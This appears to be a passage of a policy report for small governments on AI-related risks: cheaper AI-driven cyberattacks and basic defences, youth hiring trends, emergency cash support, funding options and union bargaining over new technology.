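A contract that requires a supplier to report break-ins within 24 hours doesn't make them less likely. Small public bodies used to have some protection because a skilled criminal's time was expensive and a town had little worth stealing. AI weakens that protection by making attacks cheaper.

### What an attack costs

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimates the price of a complete attack by an AI model. It estimates that such an attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge. AISI's tests have since produced lower costs. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (The Decoder) reports AISI's cost for runs of 100 million tokens on a simulated network,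 and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports its costs on the harder Zero Energy network.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000 to $10,000 | BIS estimate for a full attack |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | About a fifth of that | BIS estimate |
| Grok, DeepSeek | As little as $50 to $100 | BIS estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | AISI, median successful run on Zero Energy |
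| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | AISI, median successful run on Zero Energy |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | AISI, one test run, successful or not |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | AISI, one test run, successful or not |

The cost figures for similar Claude Opus models differ more than tenfold, probably in part because developers charge much less for text that a model has already read. The cheapest runs also produced weaker attacks.

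Suppose that one in 50 attempted attacks on small towns succeeds and that each success brings a criminal $100,000. At $7,500 an attempt, each success costs the criminal $375,000, so the attacks lose money. At $168 an attempt, each success costs $8,400. The success rate and the ransom are invented, and criminals have other expenses, but cheaper attempts can make a previously unprofitable town worth attacking. If basic defences cut the success rate to one in 1,000, each success costs $168,000 and the attacks lose money again.

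### How far the Zero Energy result applies

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in November. GPT-6 Astra also beat it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Several test conditions helped the models. AISI switched off the safeguards, left the network without defenders, and mistakenly gave the models more access at the start than it intended. In effect they began with a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz reports that the systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards and that one Windows protection was off.

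Other conditions may have held them back. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, so it offered fewer ways in than most real networks. AISI didn't measure how much a human expert could add, and it regards the results as a minimum. The lack of defenders makes the test less realistic for a bank than for a town, since few towns have anyone watching their network at night or on weekends.

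Criminals cannot count on getting a frontier model without safeguards, but open-weight models are catching up. The Decoder reports that on AISI's tests, open-weight models now match what frontier models could do about four months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If the lag stayed between four and ten months, an open-weight model would get through Zero Energy between March and September 2027, which would meet the island's trigger for faster updates. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

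### More flaws, and more fixes

The number of known flaws is rising too. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical ones, which score at least nine out of ten for severity, in the US government's public database. Researchers and companies published about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Mythos may explain part of the jump, but the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown.

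More published flaws can mean safer software, because developers usually publish a flaw along with its fix. Monthly security fixes to Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues still think that costs may favour attackers. Defenders have to protect every system all the time, so if AI makes it cheaper to find the one way in that an attacker needs, attackers can gain even when both sides adopt AI at the same pace. Companies may also do too little to find flaws in software they share, because the company that searches pays for work that benefits everyone.

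In early November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the flood of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is fairly good news for small organisations, which can fix known weaknesses without using AI themselves.

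### Costa Rica and Estonia

In April 2022, before AI made cyberattacks cheaper, the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, software that locks files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems. Conti demanded $10 million, later $20 million, and the government refused to pay. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day in office. By his count, the attackers had reached 27 public bodies.

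The tax and customs systems stayed down for about two months, until June. Traders filled in paper forms, and business groups put their early losses at around $30 million a day, an estimate that may be high because it came from the firms that lost the money. On 31 May a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Doctors lost access to digital records, and nearly 5,000 patients missed appointments on the first day. The following year the United States gave Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its defences.

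The invented island's customs officers have cleared ships on paper for two days. Costa Rica's experience suggests that they should plan for two months.

Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people, was attacked in 2007 after a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Starting in late April, attackers flooded the websites of its parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. They mostly blocked services and did not destroy data, so Estonia suffered much less damage than Costa Rica, but its government treated the attack as a warning.

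In 2008 Estonia adopted a national cyber security strategy, and NATO opened a cyber defence research centre in Tallinn. A central agency, the Information System Authority, took over protecting state networks in 2011. Estonia later placed copies of its most important databases on servers in Luxembourg, under legal protection similar to an embassy's, so that the state could keep working if it lost its own data centres.

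Estonia's Cyber Defence League gives the state access to volunteers it could not afford to hire. Its members keep their jobs at banks, telecoms companies and software firms, train together in their spare time, and can help the authorities in a serious incident. The unit belongs to the Defence League, a national volunteer force with a legal basis and a chain of command, so officials do not have to decide during an emergency whether an outsider may access a government server. A town could start with a signed agreement and background checks for three or four local specialists.

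In August 2022, after the government removed another Soviet monument, Estonia faced its heaviest attacks of this kind since 2007. Officials said most people hardly noticed them. Estonia's preparation probably helped, but commercial protection against floods of traffic had also improved greatly in those 15 years. The episode does not show how Estonia would cope with an attacker inside its networks, or how much the volunteers contributed to the success.

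### How fast small bodies can patch

In October 2026, organisations had to quickly fix two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

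Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released fixes. Details leaked on 20 October. One researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, according to Deniz (2026) in *php2shell*. The island gives technicians 30 days to install security updates, so a website there could have stayed open to attack for almost all of that time. Even the island's reserve deadline of seven days would have been too slow.

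A small team can move much faster. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours because it already had a list of which server ran which version of PHP, and scripts to update them. The post promotes the tool that held the list, but a spreadsheet could have held the same information. Sites on PHP 8.1 or older were harder to repair because the developers no longer supported those versions and published only minimal fixes for some of them. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. A town website that nobody has touched since its designer left probably runs on one of them.

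The PHP developers advised owners to take their sites offline until they could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. Attackers succeeded against decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of break-ins by late October. As with Y2K, nobody can say how much the rush to repair helped prevent one. Closing a town's website for a day does little harm, provided residents can telephone, so the town should decide in advance that the technician on duty may take the site offline without asking the mayor.

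### Five defences in order of purchase

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). These two measures come first below because they are cheap and stop many attacks before they start. The costs are rough estimates for a town with 200 staff, 200 computers and a technician paid €50,000 a year, and prices vary widely between countries.

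| Defence | First-year cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer systems exposed to the internet | €1,000 to €3,500 | An outside scan finds a system that is not on the town's list |
| 2. Fast patching | €10,000 to €20,000 | A critical fix is still missing from an exposed system after 24 hours |
| 3. Multi-factor login | €2,000 to €20,000 | An administrator or an old account can log in with only a password |
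| 4. Offline backups, restored in a test | €4,000 to €10,000 | The restored files do not open, or the restore takes longer than residents can wait |
| 5. Managed security monitoring | €24,000 to €60,000 | Nobody telephones after a test alarm at three on a Sunday morning |

A technician can reduce a town's exposure to the internet in one to three weeks. They scan the town's internet addresses from outside, ask each department why it needs the systems found, and switch off the unneeded ones or move them behind a secure login. Once a forgotten test server is off the internet, attackers cannot reach it directly and nobody has to patch it in a hurry. This reasoning and the NCSC's advice support the measure more than counts of prevented attacks do.

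Fast patching takes about a day of the technician's week and requires extra pay for someone to be on call. The PHP episode supports fast patching, although one team's account is not enough to establish how many break-ins it prevented. A hurried update can also break a service, as happened in Australia with the CrowdStrike failure, so the town should try each fix on one computer first and keep the previous version ready. A 24-hour limit makes sense for critical flaws in internet-facing systems, with seven days for everything else.

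Multi-factor login asks for a second proof besides the password, such as a code from an app or a physical key. It has the best evidence of the five measures. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that it cut the risk of an account takeover by about 99% among the business accounts they studied. Microsoft sells such systems, and the figure covers only account takeovers. Multi-factor login would not have protected an unpatched PHP server from an attack through a software flaw. Apps are free apart from staff time. Physical keys protect better against phishing, but two for each employee, at up to €50 apiece, would cost up to €20,000.

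An offline backup is a copy on a device with no connection to the network. When destructive software hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped the servers that controlled logins in every office except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut. Maersk used that office's server to rebuild its network. The town can get the same protection by disconnecting a drive after each copy. A technician should restore one full system every three months, which takes about eight days a year, and time it so the people who run each service know how long they would have to work by hand.

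Managed monitoring means paying a company to watch the network day and night and respond to alarms. It comes last because it costs about as much as the other four measures together and can do little for a town without working backups. There is little evidence of its value against AI attacks, since Zero Energy had nobody watching. A charity with no technician should reverse the order and rent its email and website from a provider that handles updates, login security and backups, while keeping its own offline copy of the client database. Because the charity then depends on that provider, it needs the same exit terms it would require of any other supplier.

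### When shared help loses its funding

For more than 20 years, small local governments in the United States could get some of this help free from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). It offered round-the-clock monitoring, scans for weaknesses, warnings about new threats and help during incidents to more than 18,000 organisations, according to StateTech (2026). Federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, and CIS says in its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* that it charges fees because of that loss.

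About eight months later, membership had fallen from 18,574 to 5,618, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access with it. Kentucky left because its officials judged membership not worth the price. Fewer bodies probably lost real protection than the drop suggests, since CIS first removed members that used few of the services.

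No single replacement has appeared. Fifteen states now pay for memberships that cover all their local governments. These cover 2,895 organisations, slightly more than the roughly 2,700 local bodies that are members without state cover. CIS gives free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with yearly budgets below $25 million. The federal cyber security agency, CISA, still offers free tools and advice, but the government has cut it back heavily, and many local officials don't know how much they can rely on it. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore the funding.

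CIS, which operates MS-ISAC, judged in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the cuts had minimal effect on the quality of its threat information. CIS has an interest in saying so, though it still collects data from about 400,000 devices. Counties that no longer receive the information can't benefit from it, however good it is. Former members may also struggle to keep affordable cyber insurance, because insurers take such memberships into account.

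The statewide memberships seem to be the better model for small places, because one state budget decision covers towns that would never have applied. A town should still list free help among its suppliers in the exposure check and note what it would cost to replace.

### Whether AI will come to favour defenders

Many people in security expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. A program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and its developers can search for them before release, while attackers have to wait. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace of fixes will fall as the backlog shrinks or stay high as better models find new flaws.

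David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers have the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker who loses control of an AI agent may lose only a few hours of work, but a town that lets an agent change its network settings could cut off its own benefit payments. Somebody therefore has to approve each step, which takes time.

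The hopeful view therefore depends on three conditions. Defenders must get the strongest models before criminals do, which depends partly on whom AI developers admit to their restricted programmes. Defenders must also be allowed to let AI make small, reversible repairs without waiting for approval. Finally, they must install the fixes, which is the hardest condition for small bodies to meet. Software developers can use AI to fix the flaws in current software within months, but a town whose website runs on a version they stopped supporting years ago will gain very little.

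## Job losses, public revenue and emergency income support

A government can notice early that jobs are disappearing and have money ready for the people who lose them, even though no public body can stop a foreign bank from handing its customer calls to an AI service. The 2026 evidence suggests that where AI has cost young people jobs, it is mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them, and much less because of layoffs. That evidence comes from rich countries with varied economies, but a place that depends on call centres for foreign clients could lose jobs much faster.

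### What the American, French and Canadian data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records from the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. In data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

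The American researchers call these facts early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. When they compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap is about 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 when they adjust for how many graduates work in each occupation. That could mean graduate jobs had other problems, or that AI affects graduate jobs most, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

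Permanent hiring of young people also fell in France, and it fell most in the occupations where AI can do or assist with the most tasks, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. They combined official records of hires and contract endings with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. Young people who already had a permanent job became less likely to leave it, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms.

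Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring or pushed more people out of work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency's economists used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Hiring of young Canadians fell, but it fell more in the jobs that AI affects least.

| Country | What the researchers measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
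|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Permanent hires at ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

### Why the results differ

The French figure looks the most alarming partly because hiring varies much more than employment does. If a firm with 100 staff usually hires ten people a year and now hires seven, its hiring has fallen by 30% but its workforce by only 3%. If fewer people also leave, the workforce may not shrink at all.

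The Canadian age group includes teenagers, who mostly work in jobs that AI can't do, such as serving in shops and restaurants. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 had passed 20% by mid-2026 and that weak hiring explained more than 89% of the rise in youth unemployment. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, also points to American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration. When hiring is weak everywhere, any extra effect from AI is hard to detect. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% during the pandemic, around 2020 and 2021, so some firms may have hired too many people then.

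The Bank of Canada and Statistics Canada disagree about how AI is affecting employment. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in jobs highly exposed to AI, although people in those jobs were no more likely to lose or leave them. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The bank followed people looking for work and compared them with the years before the pandemic, while Statistics Canada followed hiring and compared it with 2022. Both approaches are reasonable, and a government that read only one of the two would misjudge how certain the evidence is.

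Remote work may explain some of the decline that others attribute to AI, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often those that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and think it is too early to conclude that AI is replacing junior workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 18 points to 15. Remote work therefore seems to account for a small part of the American gap, while the mix of graduate jobs could account for half.

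The studies agree more about how the labour market adjusts than about how much it does. Separations did not rise in the American, French or Canadian data. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo likewise found that AI-linked changes came mainly through hiring and entry. In Sweden, an economist who worked on Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) said the decline was particularly noticeable among software developers and customer service staff. The decline in customer service matters most to places that depend on call centres.

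### Places that depend on call centres

The American job losses were spread across thousands of employers, and growth in other occupations offset most of them. Workers at a call centre that serves foreign clients have no such protection, and a client that ends its contract owes them nothing because it never employed them.

The Philippines has the most at stake. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, roughly 4% of the country's workers, and earned about $40 billion from abroad, according to the industry's trade association. Past forecasts of the industry's decline have been wrong. In 2016 the International Labour Organization judged that 89% of salaried workers in Philippine outsourcing were at high risk of automation, but the industry added about 750,000 jobs over the next nine years. However, the association has an interest in reporting good news, and most of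 that growth came before AI could hold a long telephone conversation or work through a customer's account without help.

AI has also made Philippine agents more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents at a software company, most of them in the Philippines. Agents given an AI tool that suggested replies solved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. With that increase, a centre with 1,500 agents could handle the same workload with about 1,300, but it may need all 1,500 if cheaper service brings in more work.

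Jamaica, a small state of about 2.8 million people, has a similar dependence. Its call centres and related offices employ between 50,000 and 60,000 of its roughly 1.4 million workers, about the same share as in the Philippines. Many of these jobs are in Kingston and Montego Bay. Jamaica also has fewer other large employers that could take on people who speak good English and know office software.

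The World Bank's average of 4.5% of jobs at risk in poorer countries is a poor guide to either of these two, because it includes hundreds of millions of farmers and market traders. International Monetary Fund staff estimate that about 14% of workers in the Philippines are at risk of displacement, close to the World Bank's figure for rich countries. The two institutions use different methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for a Philippine official to rely on the average for poorer countries.

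Low wages protect outsourced jobs from AI for a while. Suppose an agent costs $45,000 a year in the United States and $12,000 on the invented island, and an AI service costs $15,000 for each agent it replaces. An American company would save money by replacing its agents at home, but not those on the island. It might even send the island more of the difficult calls. If the AI service fell to $8,000, replacing the islanders would save money too, and a single new model can bring a price cut of that size. A steady payroll this year is therefore weak evidence of a steady payroll next year.

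### Finding out within a month

The island cannot wait for a study like those from Stanford or the Banque de France, but it can track hiring and departures through payroll records. Most governments that tax wages already receive a monthly list of employees from each employer. A clerk can compare this month's list with last month's and count how many people left and how many joined each large employer.

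The number of new starters gives an earlier warning than the total number of jobs. Call centres have high staff turnover. If 2.5% of the island's 1,500 agents left every month and the centres stopped replacing them, almost 400 jobs would be gone after a year, with no layoffs for newspapers to report. The island's trigger of 75 fewer jobs than three months earlier would be reached only in the third month, but the number of new starters would drop from about 38 to zero in the first. The island should add monthly new starters to its signposts, with a trigger of half the usual number for two months running.

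| Source | What it shows | Delay | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax filings | New starters and leavers at each employer | Two to six weeks | Informal workers; the self-employed |
| Unemployment benefit claims | Layoffs | One to four weeks | People who resigned; school leavers who never found a job |
| Monthly call to the ten largest employers | Plans, cancelled vacancies, contracts about to end | None | Small firms; anything an employer prefers to hide |

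The call takes about ten minutes per employer if the officer always asks the same questions: how many people started and left last month, how many vacancies the employer cancelled, when its largest client contracts end, and which tasks it has moved to software. Central banks collect information in much the same way. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of the firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, and firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over three years.

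The officer should record the numbers and dates but be skeptical of the employer's stated reasons. Critics accuse some companies of blaming AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway, and other companies may not mention AI because they fear a dispute. A union representative at the same site can often confirm or correct the employer's answer.

Many municipalities have no access to payroll filings. They can still track job losses by calling local employers, counting late rents in municipal housing and asking the local school how many of last summer's leavers have found work. These measures cost almost nothing, but they are rough, and tenants fall behind on rent only after their savings run out.

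### What the treasury loses

In the exposure check, the island would lose $3.6 million a year in tax and contributions if all its call-centre jobs went. The treasury would also lose sales and profit taxes. An agent on $12,000 takes home $9,600 and spends most of it locally. If the agent's income for the year falls to $3,600 of emergency support and the island charges a 10% sales tax, the treasury loses about $600 more per person, or $900,000 in all. Profit taxes from the call centres and nearby shops would fall later, usually after the companies file their accounts.

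How much revenue a government loses when jobs disappear depends on its mix of taxes. Some countries exempt outsourcing companies from most profit tax to attract them, and the companies' low-paid workers may earn too little to pay income tax. When those jobs go, the government loses mainly social contributions and sales tax. Its budget looks safer, but the loss may fall on its pension and health funds, which often have no reserve for it.

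The same shock may take longer to reach a municipality's budget, which can look healthy for the first months if the municipality collects no wage tax and pays no unemployment benefit. Then the call centre's offices stand empty, their owner contests the property tax, and families ask for help with rent. A town that depends on one large building for its property tax should list that building in its exposure check alongside the employer.

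### Togo's Novissi

Emergency support has to reach people before their savings run out, and Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, showed that a poor government can provide it quickly. The government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 at the beginning of April 2020 and opened a cash programme called Novissi on 8 April. Officials and engineers had built it in about ten days. Most Togolese workers have informal jobs and appear on no payroll, so the government could not use tax records to find them.

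People registered by dialling a short code on any mobile phone, without needing the internet, and entering their voter card number. Software checked the details against the electoral roll, which the government had updated for the presidential election that February. The roll listed the home districts and occupations of about 3.6 million adults. People qualified if they lived in an area under restrictions and had an informal occupation, such as hairdresser or motorcycle-taxi driver.

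Novissi sent the money by mobile payment, often within minutes. Women received 12,250 CFA francs a month (about $21, or 35% of the monthly minimum wage) and men 10,500 (about $18, or 30%), in two instalments. The government paid women more because they usually buy the family's food. By official figures, the programme reached about 820,000 people, roughly a quarter of adults, and paid out 13.3 billion CFA francs (about $24 million). That comes to about $29 a person, too little to live on for long.

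The American charity GiveDirectly funded a second phase in poor rural areas, and researchers helped to choose the recipients. The researchers used satellite images and survey data to pick the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative areas. Then they trained a model to estimate each subscriber's poverty from phone records, such as how often the person called and topped up. The programme paid those who, by the model's estimate, lived on less than $1.25 a day.

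Emily Aiken and colleagues tested this targeting in a 2022 paper in *Nature*. The phone model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than paying by area or occupation, but 9% to 35% more than a full register of every household's circumstances would have. Togo had no such register. A later randomised trial of the rural phase, by many of the same researchers, found that recipients had better food security and mental health and felt better off than people who had not received the money. The trial did not cover the first payments in the capital, Lomé, so it does not show how much those helped.

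Novissi left out people it could not identify through its two lists. Only about 65% of individuals owned a phone, although 85% of households had at least one. People without a voter card and most foreign residents could not register, and people whose occupation on the roll was wrong or out of date received nothing. The rural model also had no data on people who rarely used a phone, who are often among the poorest.

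The island has an easier task because its treasury already holds a payroll list of its call-centre workers. It should write to them before any shock to confirm a bank account or mobile number and fill in any missing details. Jamaica did something similar in 2020, when it paid people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic and checked their claims against records that employers had filed with the tax authority. Togo had its electoral roll ready because an election happened to fall that year, but a government that prepares its list in advance doesn't have to rely on such timing.

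### Paying without proof that AI was the cause

A special benefit for people who lose their jobs to AI could be awarded inconsistently, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was in the United States. TAA, which began in 1962 and which Congress allowed to lapse in 2022, offered retraining and extra months of income support to workers laid off because of imports. A group of workers first had to petition the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports had caused their layoffs. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, so a worker's chance of help depended partly on which investigator handled the petition.

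Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder still. Economists disagree on this even with millions of payroll records, so an island labour ministry could not realistically settle it for 1,500 people in a few weeks. A benefit that pays out after any sudden mass layoff, whatever the cause, avoids the question and gives employers no reason to exaggerate or hide their use of AI. It also covers layoffs caused by a hurricane or a cannery closure, so it is useful even if AI causes few job losses.

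A benefit tied to a lost job misses people hurt by a hiring freeze, such as school leavers who expected to start at the call centre. The island could let people under 25 claim after three months of registered job search. Giving 200 of them the same support as the laid-off agents would cost $720,000.

### Short-time work, wage insurance and retraining

Cash keeps people housed and fed, but they still need to find another job. Governments mostly combine it with one of three measures, and the strength of the evidence for each depends on whether the lost work will return.

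Short-time work lets an employer cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them, while the state replaces part of the lost pay. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that in France during the 2008–09 recession it saved jobs at firms whose revenue had fallen steeply, but was mostly a windfall for firms that were not in serious trouble. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that it kept many more people in work, but when demand did not come back, it kept workers in weak firms and slowed their move to better ones. A bank that has moved its calls to an AI service will probably not move them back, so the island should offer short-time work for only a few months, and only to call centres that can show that they have new contracts coming.

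Wage insurance pays people who accept a new job at lower pay. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, subject to a cap. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned over $18,000 more in total over the next four years. The comparison is convincing because people just under and just over 50 are otherwise much alike. However, the study covers older American workers in a large labour market, and wage insurance can do little where nobody is hiring.

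Retraining has the most contradictory record. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica evaluated Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for the Labor Department by comparing participants with similar laid-off workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year, participants were still earning about $3,300 less. Many had spent two years in training and then looked for work in a deep recession, and the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

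Hyman found a better result with a stronger method. He followed about 300,000 people and compared similar workers who were approved or rejected almost by chance, depending on which investigator handled their case. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Their yearly earnings advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, though gains lasted longer in states that offered shorter training.

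AI adds a difficulty that TAA did not have, because a worker's next occupation may be as exposed as the last one. An agent could spend two years learning bookkeeping and then find that the field has stopped hiring beginners. Short courses are less risky when they train people for vacancies that a local employer has already promised to fill. The table shows what each measure might cost the island in its first year.

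| Measure | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1,500 people receive $600 a month for six months | $5.4 million |
| Short-time work | 1,500 people work half their hours for six months; the state pays 60% of the lost wages | $2.7 million |
| Wage insurance | 500 people move from $12,000 jobs to $8,000 jobs; the state pays half the difference | $1 million |
| Short courses | 300 people, at $2,000 each | $0.6 million |

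Wage insurance costs $2,000 a person for a year, compared with $3,600 for six months of cash, and people who receive it are paying tax and contributions again. The island should pay cash from the first week and let people exchange it for wage insurance as soon as they find any job. Most of the retraining money can wait until it is clear which employers are hiring.

### Where the $5.4 million comes from

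The $5.4 million for cash support is 1.8% of the island's yearly budget. A flat $600 a month replaces 60% of an agent's wage, up from half in the exposure check, and is simpler to administer because the treasury does not have to calculate each person's entitlement. Lost tax and contributions add $3.6 million and lost sales tax adds $900,000, for a first-year total of $9.9 million, or 3.3% of the budget. Support stops after six months, but the lost revenue continues until people find work.

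Saving $5.4 million over five years would take $1.08 million a year, which is more than the island's entire annual preparation budget of $1 million. A 1% levy on the call centres' $18 million payroll would raise only $180,000 a year and take 30 years to fill the fund. A levy on all 45,000 workers would spread the cost better. If they earn $10,000 on average, a levy of 0.25% of wages would raise about $1.1 million a year and fill the fund in just under five years. Other workers may object to paying for the call centres, which is another reason for the benefit to cover mass layoffs in any industry.

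Five years may be too long to wait, so the treasury needs a smaller reserve that is ready sooner. One month of support for everyone costs $900,000, which the treasury could save by setting aside $180,000 a year for five years or $300,000 a year for three. That would give the cabinet a month to arrange the rest. If the losses came gradually, the same reserve would support 250 people for the full six months.

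The government will probably borrow the rest. A five-year loan of $4.5 million at 5% interest would cost about $1.04 million a year to repay. Lenders will charge more once the island's largest private employer has closed, so the treasury should agree a standby credit line while the call centres are still busy. The World Bank already offers such loans for natural disasters and health emergencies, and a government could ask it to include sudden mass layoffs. Insurance shared with neighbouring states could cover some of the risk, although a single new AI model could cut call-centre jobs in every member state at once.

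A reserve helps only if someone has the authority to pay it out. The cheapest part of the preparation is a short law, passed before a crisis, that sets the amount, the duration, the trigger and the official who may start payments. At the island's second trigger, 300 lost jobs, six months of support costs $1.08 million, slightly more than the reserve holds. The law should therefore let the treasury spend the reserve at that point and give the cabinet one month to find the difference.

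## What unions can bargain for and monitor

A union can act while the employer is still choosing the software, whereas emergency payments reach people after they have lost their jobs. Few unions employ anyone who can examine a computer system, but Norwegian metalworkers found a way to overcome this problem in the early 1970s.

### A union that did its own research

In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, then the country's largest union, resolved at its annual meeting to work out a response to the new computer systems its members faced for planning and controlling production. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist, and Olav Terje Bergo worked with the union from January 1971 until shortly before the summer of 1973. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Bergo (1975) describe this work as Norway's first major research project run by a union without employers.

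The union based its national demands on what members learned in their own workplaces. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) reports that the project produced textbooks, training programmes and technology agreements. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general agreement on computer systems. It required managers to explain planned systems to shop stewards in language a non-specialist could follow, early enough for them to respond. Workers could also elect a steward to deal with computer questions.

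These terms suited a union without engineers because the employer had to explain the systems. A machinist who had taken the union's course could ask what a system recorded about each worker and who would see it. The union also kept the textbooks after the researchers left.

Researchers disagree about how much this achieved. Bjerknes and Bratteteig call the project a success because it combined local action with a national strategy, and credit it and similar projects with laws and agreements still in force in 1994. *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) examined workplaces across Scandinavia and found no major effect on daily practice. Local unions lacked time and knowledge, and they often heard about a system only after managers had made the important decisions. The work often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Denmark's national agreement required employers to announce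 changes and listen to the response, but gave workers no veto.

In a later project, begun in 1981, researchers and Nordic printing workers designed a newspaper layout system meant to keep skilled printers in control. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* bought the technology, but its managers refused the new way of organising work, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. The software company ran short of money before it finished a commercial version.

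Both judgements can be right, since good rules can exist alongside unchanged habits. The evidence is mostly case studies, which cannot show how Norwegian factories would have fared without the agreements. *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* finds the laws and institutions of the 1970s still in place, although their purpose had shifted from workplace democracy towards productivity.

### What the clauses require

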